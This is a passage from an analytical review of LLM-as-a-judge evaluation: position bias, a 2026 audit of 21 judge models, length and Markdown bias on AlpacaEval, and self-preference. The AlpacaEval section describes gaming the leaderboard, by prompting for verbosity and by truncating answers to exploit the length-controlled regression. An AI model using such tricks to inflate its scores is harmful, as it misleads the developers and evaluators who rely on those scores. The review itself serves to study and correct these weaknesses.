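If the order is fixed, position bias can make a modest improvement look like a large win or a loss. This happened by accident in one of Gondara and colleagues' tournaments, where the program always showed the candidate that came earlier in its list first. With four candidates, Nemotron chose the one at the top of the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek chose the one at the bottom 44.6% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would have been about 25%.

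Evaluators who use both orders either average the two results or require both orders to agree and call everything else a tie. If the judge always picks a winner, these rules give the same win rate, because a win and a loss average to 0.5, the same as a tie. They differ when the judge declares a tie in one order and a win in the other, which counts as 0.75 under averaging and 0.5 under the stricter rule. Evaluators can also choose the order at random and ask once, which halves the number of calls but adds noise. In the example, this also gives 56% on average. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a variant for tournaments that need a winner, in which the program picks one of the two answers at random when the orders disagree.

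Counting flips as half a win pulls the result towards 50%. If c is the share of consistent verdicts and w is the new model's share of those, then

win rate = 0.5 + c × (w − 0.5)

In the example, c and w are both 0.6, which gives a win rate of 56%. A steadier judge with the same preferences and a c of 0.9 would give 59%. A developer who switched to that judge would see a three-point gain even though neither model had changed. For this reason, Gondara and colleagues compare win rates only when they come from the same judge.

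Shi and colleagues object that counting flips as ties is useful in practice but doesn't reduce the bias. They are right that the judge is as biased as before, but swapping does fix the most serious problem with the win rate, because neither model gains from its position any longer. Swapping can't recover the verdicts an unbiased judge would have given on those 200 prompts, so any difference people would have seen there is lost.

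The evidence on whether balancing improves agreement with people is mixed. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines a related bias, in which a judge favours scores at certain positions in the list of options. Balancing the order of the options removed that bias by construction. It also detectably improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 cases, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias, and never reduced agreement.

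Evaluators who fit a Bradley-Terry model can instead estimate the bias along with the models' strengths, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) builds on. In the simplest version, the formula gains one term for the answer in the first position:

P(A beats B when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b))

The data must include enough comparisons in each order to estimate b separately from the strengths, but not every pair has to appear in both orders.

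### The audit of 21 judges

GPT-4 in 2023 was one judge on one benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026, from small models such as Qwen 3 8B to the leading models of that spring, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had labelled A, B or tie.
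- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, in areas such as maths and coding.
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

For each judge, the 2026 audit measured agreement with the labels, the effect of swapping the order of the answers, and test-retest reliability, or how closely the judge's verdicts match when it sees the same items again. The last three columns below come from MT-Bench.

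| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Test-retest | Bias score | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
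| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |

The ranking of the judges changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. (Norman and colleagues give the largest shift as 14 places in some passages and 15 in others. The smaller number fits a ranking without Claude Sonnet 4. With all 21 judges included, only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on every benchmark, although they also say this of Claude Opus 4.6.)

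Many of the smaller shifts in rank may be due to chance. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, and neighbours in the ranking are 0.006 apart on average. Even if the 2,391 comparisons were independent, the standard error of each kappa would be about 0.015, so chance could easily move a judge several places. Norman and colleagues report no error bars. Llama's fall is far too large to be noise, though, since its kappa on JudgeBench is less than a third of Claude Opus 4.6's.

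JudgeBench also differs in testing whether a judge can identify the correct answer, which for a hard maths problem more or less requires solving it. *JudgeBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that a judge based on GPT-4o was right 56.57% of the time, not far above chance. In the 2026 audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of the labels. That is real progress in checking answers, but it is only weak evidence of whether a judge's preferences in advice or poetry resemble anyone else's.

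### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues claim in the audit that plain agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. They give the example of a judge with 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three possible labels.

The numbers don't fit that explanation. With 85% agreement and chance agreement of one third,

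κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

Correcting for chance would reduce 0.85 to 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 0.71. The judge and the people would both have to choose one particular label more than 80% of the time, on a benchmark that Norman and colleagues describe as balanced. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, though Norman and colleagues argue that they raise it. Three equally common labels produce less chance agreement than two, and much less than a lopsided set.

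Ties are a better explanation. Norman and colleagues exclude every item that people labelled a tie from their agreement figure, which they call exact match, but they don't mention doing so for kappa. If kappa includes the ties, the two figures cover different items, and kappa counts the ones on which judges and people disagree most.

Older results support this. Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement with ties included. If chance agreement is one third, that gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly the disputed figure. Soumik kept ties in both measures on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and reported 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of about 0.36, close to one third. The audit's own figures are also consistent on RewardBench, where the labels include no ties. With two balanced labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.91, and Norman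 and colleagues report 0.898.

The gap of 34 to 41 points therefore comes mostly from dropping ties from one figure and, very probably, keeping them in the other. Correcting for chance alone would take about 7.5 points off an agreement rate of 85%. Norman and colleagues are still right that the usual 85% is too favourable, because it leaves out the hard cases.

Pairs of human raters in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed 63% of the time when ties were included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. By this measure, a kappa near 0.48 means that most of the 21 judges agree with a person about as well as another person does. They also do no better than GPT-4 did in 2023, even though some are far stronger models. This suggests that disagreement among the human raters now limits MT-Bench scores more than the judges' ability does.

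### Repeatable and biased

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges tested for it, at 0.992, and also the highest bias score of all, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar combination. This is the usual gap between reliability and validity, though Norman and colleagues call it a paradox. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but biased. High repeatability doesn't cause bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very repeatable and had few flips. The audit ran every judge at a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, which makes high repeatability easier to achieve.

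Repeatability is just as poor a guide to whether a judge agrees with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B to 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine human raters, who agreed with each other very closely.

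Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote also does little to help. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the errors of repeated votes by one Qwen3 judge were almost perfectly correlated. Increasing the votes from one to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A judge with a low bias score can still give verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues define the score as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer in the first position and each pair appears in both orders. This measures whether the judge favours one position on average. If a judge favours the first answer on 10% of pairs and the second on another 10%, the two effects cancel and the score is zero, yet a fifth of its verdicts depend on the order. MiniMax M2.7 has one of the lowest scores in the audit, 0.020, but 18.1% of its verdicts flip when the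 answers are swapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly twice the bias score but flips on only 3.5%.

The audit's range of bias scores, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, may also partly reflect how often each judge declares a tie. If a tie counts as a comparison that A did not win, a judge that often declares ties will have a high score without favouring either position. Without ties, the score can't exceed half the flip rate, because a judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives each position one win. Qwen 3 8B's score is about twice what its flip rate of 18.9% allows. Ties may be the main cause, although the two figures come from separate runs.

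The conclusion about Qwen 3 8B doesn't depend on that score, since its flip rate is also the highest of the judges tested on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, its flip rate rises to 36.7%. Several other judges also flipped more often there, including Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%. This fits the earlier account of close answers if "close" means that the judge rates them as similar in quality. When a judge can't tell which solution is correct, it rates both as equally good and chooses based on their order.

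A judge that shows little bias on one task may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias score of 0.041 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* tested it on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, where 908 of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers. In 794 of those, it chose whichever answer came second both times.

 The statistical model in *BayesJudge* (2026) puts GPT-4o-mini's lean towards the second answer at about a quarter of Haiku's, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's close to zero.

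### Judging without reasoning

Several judges in the audit are reasoning models, which normally write a long chain of thought before they answer. Norman and colleagues switched this off or minimized it where they could, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from using up the space for the verdict. They had predicted that three such models would have bias scores below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Because they suppressed the reasoning, we can't conclude from this result whether reasoning reduces position bias, and they don't claim that their figures apply to judges that reason.

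Other evidence is mixed. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the small model Qwen 3 4B judged more consistently with its thinking mode on. Excluding length bias, its consistency across several tests rose from 83–91% to 91–94%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for four small models that chose between economic options. When the prompt told them to explain their reasoning first, position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. Those models were choosing for themselves rather than judging answers, so the first result is more relevant here. But it covers only one small model, so anyone who uses a large reasoning model as a judge will have to measure its bias with reasoning on.

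### The validation protocol

Norman and colleagues end with a minimum set of checks to run before relying on a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, alongside plain agreement.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the bias score.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at a temperature of zero, without reusing stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
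5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that the bias score is below 0.10.

These checks are easy to run and most would catch problems, but two need changes. Kappa and plain agreement should be computed on the same items, with ties included in both or in neither. The flip rate should be reported with the bias score, because a judge can pass the last check even when the order of the answers decides many of its verdicts. GPT-4o-mini passes with a test-retest reliability of 0.959 and a bias score of 0.047, yet 38.0% of its verdicts on JudgeBench flip when the order changes.

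Even with these repairs, the protocol misses some kinds of error. Swapping the order of the answers exposes a preference for a position, but not a preference for longer answers or the judge's own writing, which persists in both orders and on every repetition. Agreement with human labels doesn't reveal mistakes that the human raters share, such as trusting confident prose. Kappa also treats each label as the only correct verdict, even where a reasonable person could have given another.

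Google recommends running at least two different models as judges and comparing their assessments, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). This can reveal where the judges disagree. But in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, panels of different models did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent, so agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges.

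The protocol also relies on benchmarks whose pairs may be much easier to judge than the developer's own. The MT-Bench votes collected by Zheng and colleagues include comparisons between models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, and agreement between GPT-4 and people fell to about 70% when the models were closely matched. A developer who compares two versions of one model should expect agreement closer to 70%, and can check by having people judge a sample of those pairs.

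## Length and formatting: AlpacaEval

Swapping the order of two answers can't reveal a judge's preference for longer ones. This preference became a practical problem on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2023 and to which developers submitted more than 100 models.

### How AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed prompts. Its developers chose them from earlier test sets to resemble the requests people typed into an online demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. The model under test answers every prompt. A judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, in random order, and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so an answer that the judge prefers with probability 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a win. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a full run costs under $10 and takes under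 three minutes.

Fixing the prompts, baseline and judge makes the win rates comparable, but every score depends on those three choices. The first version compared models with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and used GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Version 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge, and GPT-4's score fell to 23.6% against the stronger baseline.

### How longer answers raised win rates

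The developers knew that their judge favoured long answers, but they did not correct for it at first because people did too. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, human raters chose the longer one 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge 68%. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of human raters on 62.2% of pairs, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater.

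A public leaderboard gave developers a reason to exploit the preference for longer answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this was easy to do. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Preference tuning could produce the same effect unintentionally. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average scores and the concise ones the lowest, so training against any of them would probably encourage longer answers. DPO lengthened the answers of TÜLU 2, a family of open models. The largest model's average answer grew from 184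 to 267 words, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 7.3% to 15.7%.

By March 2024, some preference-tuned open models ranked above much stronger commercial ones on AlpacaEval. A DPO-tuned version of the open model Mistral wrote about 2,600 characters per answer and won 34.9% of comparisons, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote about 1,100 characters and won 15.8%. The Mistral model also had an advantage because each of its answers was selected as the best of 16 attempts.

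### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for probabilities, to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, it predicts

P(judge prefers m) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside the brackets are:

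- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- **Length:** d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function levels off, so that a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
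- **Prompt difficulty:** γ_x describes how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b describes how much that matters in this matchup.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the prompt difficulties from all the models together. They then fit the other terms separately for each model, so that a new entry doesn't change existing scores. Finally, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predictions:

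length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over prompts of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on 800 equally difficult prompts. On half of them its answers are as long as the baseline's, and on the other half they are 400 characters longer:

| Prompts | Extra length | Raw win rate | Predicted at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 52% | 52% |
| 400 | 400 characters | 68% | 52% |
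| All 800 | | 60% | 52% |

The standard deviation of the length difference is 200 characters, so d/s is 2 for the longer answers and tanh(2) is about 0.96. The regression fits these results with a strength difference of 0.08 and a φ of 0.70, which gives win rates of σ(0.08) = 52% at equal length and σ(0.08 + 0.70 × 0.96) = 68% for the longer answers. Removing the length term therefore lowers the model's overall win rate from 60% to 52%.

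On the real leaderboard, the adjustment lowered the tuned Mistral entry's score from 34.9% to 30.0% and raised the score of GPT-4's June 2023 version from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models that had gone through RLHF dropped the most places. Instructing a model to be concise or detailed also changed its score much less. GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% with the adjustment, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% without it.

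Dubois and colleagues also found that adjusting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Arena's public ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The evidence for this gain is moderate, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) later found a much bigger rise, from 0.81 to 0.95, across 20 models in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. But they used a version of the Arena ranking that was itself adjusted for style, so removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval was bound to bring the two closer.

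The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the latter to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. An entry with no real content later reached a top score despite length control.

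### Does the extra length carry useful content?

In the example above, the model won 68% of comparisons when its answers were longer. If the extra 400 characters contained worked examples that the baseline had left out, the adjustment removes credit for real quality. If they only restated the question and summarised the answer, it removes bias. The regression would return 52% in both cases, because the lengths and verdicts would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read the answers or run an experiment that changes length and content separately.

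Hu and colleagues ran such experiments with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The original answers beat versions that repeated the same text three times and versions filled with broad, unrelated detail, so the judge wasn't rewarding length alone. They conclude that longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information. However, they measured information by conditional entropy, a statistical quantity that doesn't show whether a reader would want the additional material.

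They also had people compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three instructions: to be concise, to be detailed, and to be detailed, relevant and logical. The people made each comparison with AlpacaEval's usual baseline and with another GPT-4 answer of similar length:

| Instruction | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
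| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues argue that length control is unreliable because the raw win rate is much closer to human preferences against the usual baseline. But length control is meant to estimate the win rate at equal length, which the last column tests better. The length-controlled figure is closer to that column than the raw one in all three rows. It still underrates the last set of answers by 9.5 points, so in that case it probably discounted some real quality.

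Which column matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing which answers to give users may care that people preferred the detailed ones, whatever the reason, but one who wants to know whether training made the model's answers better rather than longer should look at comparisons of similar length. DPO improved TÜLU 2's win rate on both tests. In log-odds, the scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses, the gain at similar length was between a third and almost a half smaller than on AlpacaEval, so most of the improvement came from something other than length.

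Another approach counts as bias only the preference for length that people don't share. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's accuracy on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer with its accuracy on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o with various published judging prompts. Every combination of model and prompt favoured longer answers more than people did, and more strongly in conversations than in summaries. This gives a clear standard but assumes that people weigh length correctly, which is doubtful if they are also impressed by long answers they haven't read carefully.

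### The choice of baseline

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent and ranks them by the results. This works if the judge's preferences are transitive. Suppose instead that the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. The evaluator could then put any of the three models first by choosing the baseline. With A as the baseline, C comes first with a 60% win rate. A comes first when the baseline is B, and B comes first when it is C.

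Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, cycles occurred on about 4% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was over 20% in every case. Position bias caused some of the cycles, but others occurred on prompts where swapping the order of the answers never changed GPT-4 Turbo's preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria vary between comparisons. It might weigh accuracy more heavily in one pair and detail in another.

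Averaged over all the prompts, with every pair shown in both orders, the results contained no complete cycles between models, only milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%. GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should have done the same, but it won 72%.

Small inconsistencies can still change a ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of these rankings. Some of these changes would happen even with a perfectly transitive judge, because models with nearly equal win rates can swap places by chance.

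Their remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Combined with length control, this raised the correlation with the style-adjusted Arena ranking from 0.950 to 0.964, a small gain compared with that from length control. The method also requires many comparisons. Adding a model to a 20-model leaderboard takes 19 matchups, though a tournament that pairs models of similar strength needs only about five. Comparing two versions of one model directly avoids the problem.

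### Do newer judges still favour long answers?

AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard's last update was in December 2024. But developers still use model judges, and two recent studies have conflicting results on whether those judges favour longer responses.

The 2026 audit of 21 judges found almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that length bias no longer needs much emphasis when evaluators use standard prompts for pairwise comparison, but they warn against extending this conclusion to other prompts and tasks.

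Soumik instead built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, with more elaboration but no new facts. The longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders |
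|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

(These figures come from the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The original analysis had confused an answer's length with its position.)

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to about 0.28 either way. The negative scores for Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is probably real. The judges also penalised the loss of important content. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

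The two studies measured different things. Soumik tried to hold the content constant and made one answer almost three times as long, while the audit used ordinary answers from different models, which also differ in quality. The prompts differed too, and Soumik's results show that changing the prompt can be enough to reverse the sign. The choice of judges can't explain the disagreement, because the audit included all five of Soumik's.

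None of this fully explains the audit's result. On ordinary answers, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length, because better answers are often longer. The way the analysis combined the two orders may have hidden this correlation. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer. If that answer is in position A, the verdict is A, and after the swap the verdict is B. If the analysis doesn't also reverse the sign of the length difference, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is zero, even though the judge chose on length alone. Norman and colleagues don't say how they coded the verdicts, so this is a guess, but their result is only weak evidence that length bias has gone away.

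Soumik's test also has problems. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be padded was shorter than the original. Some readers may also find elaboration helpful even when it adds no facts, and Soumik did not check these pairs with human raters. A larger set of padded answers, also judged by people, would provide stronger evidence than either study.

### Formatting

Soumik found a larger effect from Markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges compared 50 answers in Markdown with the same content in plain prose, in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Without ties, a score of 0.76 means the judge chooses the Markdown version 88% of the time. The audit didn't test formatting.

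Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, and the judges' choices partly fit the idea that they prefer Markdown for this reason. Claude chose Markdown every time for maths but showed no preference for creative writing. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs to see whether people felt the same. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. This suggests that most of the judges overvalue formatting, but two people are too few to show by how much, especially as they agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

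If a model uses more headings and bullet points after preference tuning, its win rate could therefore rise with no change in content. Soumik recommends converting both answers to the same format before judging, which is sensible for comparing content but also removes any real benefit the formatting gave the reader. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression behind length control could include a term for formatting. Arena makes a similar adjustment to human votes. As with length, though, the regression doesn't show whether the formatting helped.

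### Can better prompts remove these biases?

Soumik compared nine judging strategies, including a plain prompt. In the most successful one on MT-Bench, the judge reasoned step by step and scored five criteria, then judged again with the answers swapped, and a flipped verdict counted as a tie. Agreement with human votes rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. It hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

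The strategy that improved agreement also moved Claude, Flash and Llama further towards longer answers, and Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. These shifts are small enough to be chance, but we would expect them if the human voters also liked long answers. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the preference for Markdown, to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No strategy reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

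Results also depended on the benchmark. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, plain swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Swapping produces ties, which are always wrong on LLMBar but can match the human label on MT-Bench, where people called 24% of Soumik's sample a tie. Step-by-step reasoning worked better on LLMBar, raising Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

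## Do model judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge that favours headings and long answers will tend to favour models that write that way, possibly including itself. According to Lagonsin, Google warns in its guidance that judges may also score answers from related models more highly.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a weaker model's and picks its own 80% of the time. If an unbiased judge would also pick them 80% of the time, there is no bias, but if it would pick them only 65% of the time, the other 15 percentage points are bias. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a separate estimate of quality, and studies of self-preference differ mainly in where they get it.

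### Self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models can identify their own writing. They counted a judge as self-preferring if it scored its own texts above others that human annotators considered equally good. Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of other models and people better than chance. Evaluators usually hide the models' names, but a judge may still infer who wrote an answer from the text.

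To test whether recognising their own answers leads models to favour them, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised themselves. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. This is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison of existing models, where both might rise together simply because some models are more capable. The obvious alternative explanations also failed in their controlled experiments. However, fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing could also make it more sensitive to certain features of that writing, and this sensitivity, rather than recognition itself, might raise the scores.

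The discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum's post on the paper includes an explanation of how a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. To mark a multiple-choice answer, a judge more or less has to answer the question itself and compare. Two copies of one model will often choose the same option, so one will tend to mark the other's answer as correct. A person who marked their own exam a week later, without knowing whose it was, would do the same.

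The two explanations need different remedies. Rewriting the answers in another style might keep the judge from recognising them, but it would not correct an error that the judge shares with the model that wrote them.

### Questions with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks whose answers can be checked objectively: maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions, and short programs that either pass or fail their tests. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three kinds of task.

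To see whether those choices were justified, the researchers looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They called a judge's choice of its own answer legitimate if that answer was the correct one. On the maths problems, 96.6% of the largest Qwen model's choices of its own answers were legitimate.

That figure is weaker evidence of fair judging than it looks, because a strong model's own answer is usually the correct one. Suppose the model wrote the correct answer in 90 of 100 such pairs. If it chose itself every time without reading either answer, 90% of its choices would still be legitimate. Bias would show in the other ten pairs, where the judge's answer was wrong and its opponent's was right. In cases like these, the same Qwen model preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on questions of fact. Stronger models did this at a higher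 rate than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

Chen, Wei and colleagues call it harmful self-preference when a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. The harm is real, but much of it may come from bad maths rather than favouritism. A judge that worked through a problem and got 42 will probably prefer 42 to the correct answer, whoever wrote it. A stronger model also fails mainly on harder problems, where its mistake may be more convincing to it. Isolating self-preference would require showing the judge the same wrong answer from another author and checking whether it chose that answer less often.

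Judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and judges trained to produce long chains of reasoning made the fewest. This fits the idea that many of these choices were ordinary errors, because reasoning gives the judge a second attempt at the problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to open-ended requests, partly because these often contain checkable claims, such as the facts in a persuasive essay. That seems right for the facts, but it's less clear why a second attempt would change which poems a judge prefers.

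### Gold judges

For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimated quality with a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they called gold judges. They started from the Bradley-Terry formula and added a bias term b to the quality gap δ between the judge's answer and its opponent's. Their measure of self-preference is

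average over prompts of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where σ turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning. In practice, they subtracted the win rate that the gold judges gave a model's answers from the win rate the model gave them itself.

One of their comparisons on 500 AlpacaEval prompts shows why this matters. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. When Llama judged, Qwen's answers won only 50.0%, so it looks as though Qwen favours itself. But the gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. (If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of the prompts, the margin of error is a little over four points either way, so only Llama's result is much of a sign of bias.)

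The largest effects came from small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its answers by 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while Qwen2.5-14B overrated its own by 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased and recommend them as judges. The recommendation is sound, but a small model that judges poorly could produce the same numbers without favouring itself. If the gold judges gave it a win rate of 5% and it chose winners at random, it would give itself 50% and appear to have a bias of 45 points.

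The method also depends on the gold judges being right on average. In a check on 100 prompts, they gave the stronger of two Llama models a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% from human annotators. The gold judges and the annotators picked the same answer on 74 of the prompts. With those win rates, chance agreement is about 54%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.43. That is well below the roughly 0.62 for two people on MT-Bench, who agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out. The overall win rate is therefore more trustworthy than the individual verdicts. However, if all three gold judges favour the same kind of prose, a judge that favours a different kind will look biased for or against itself.

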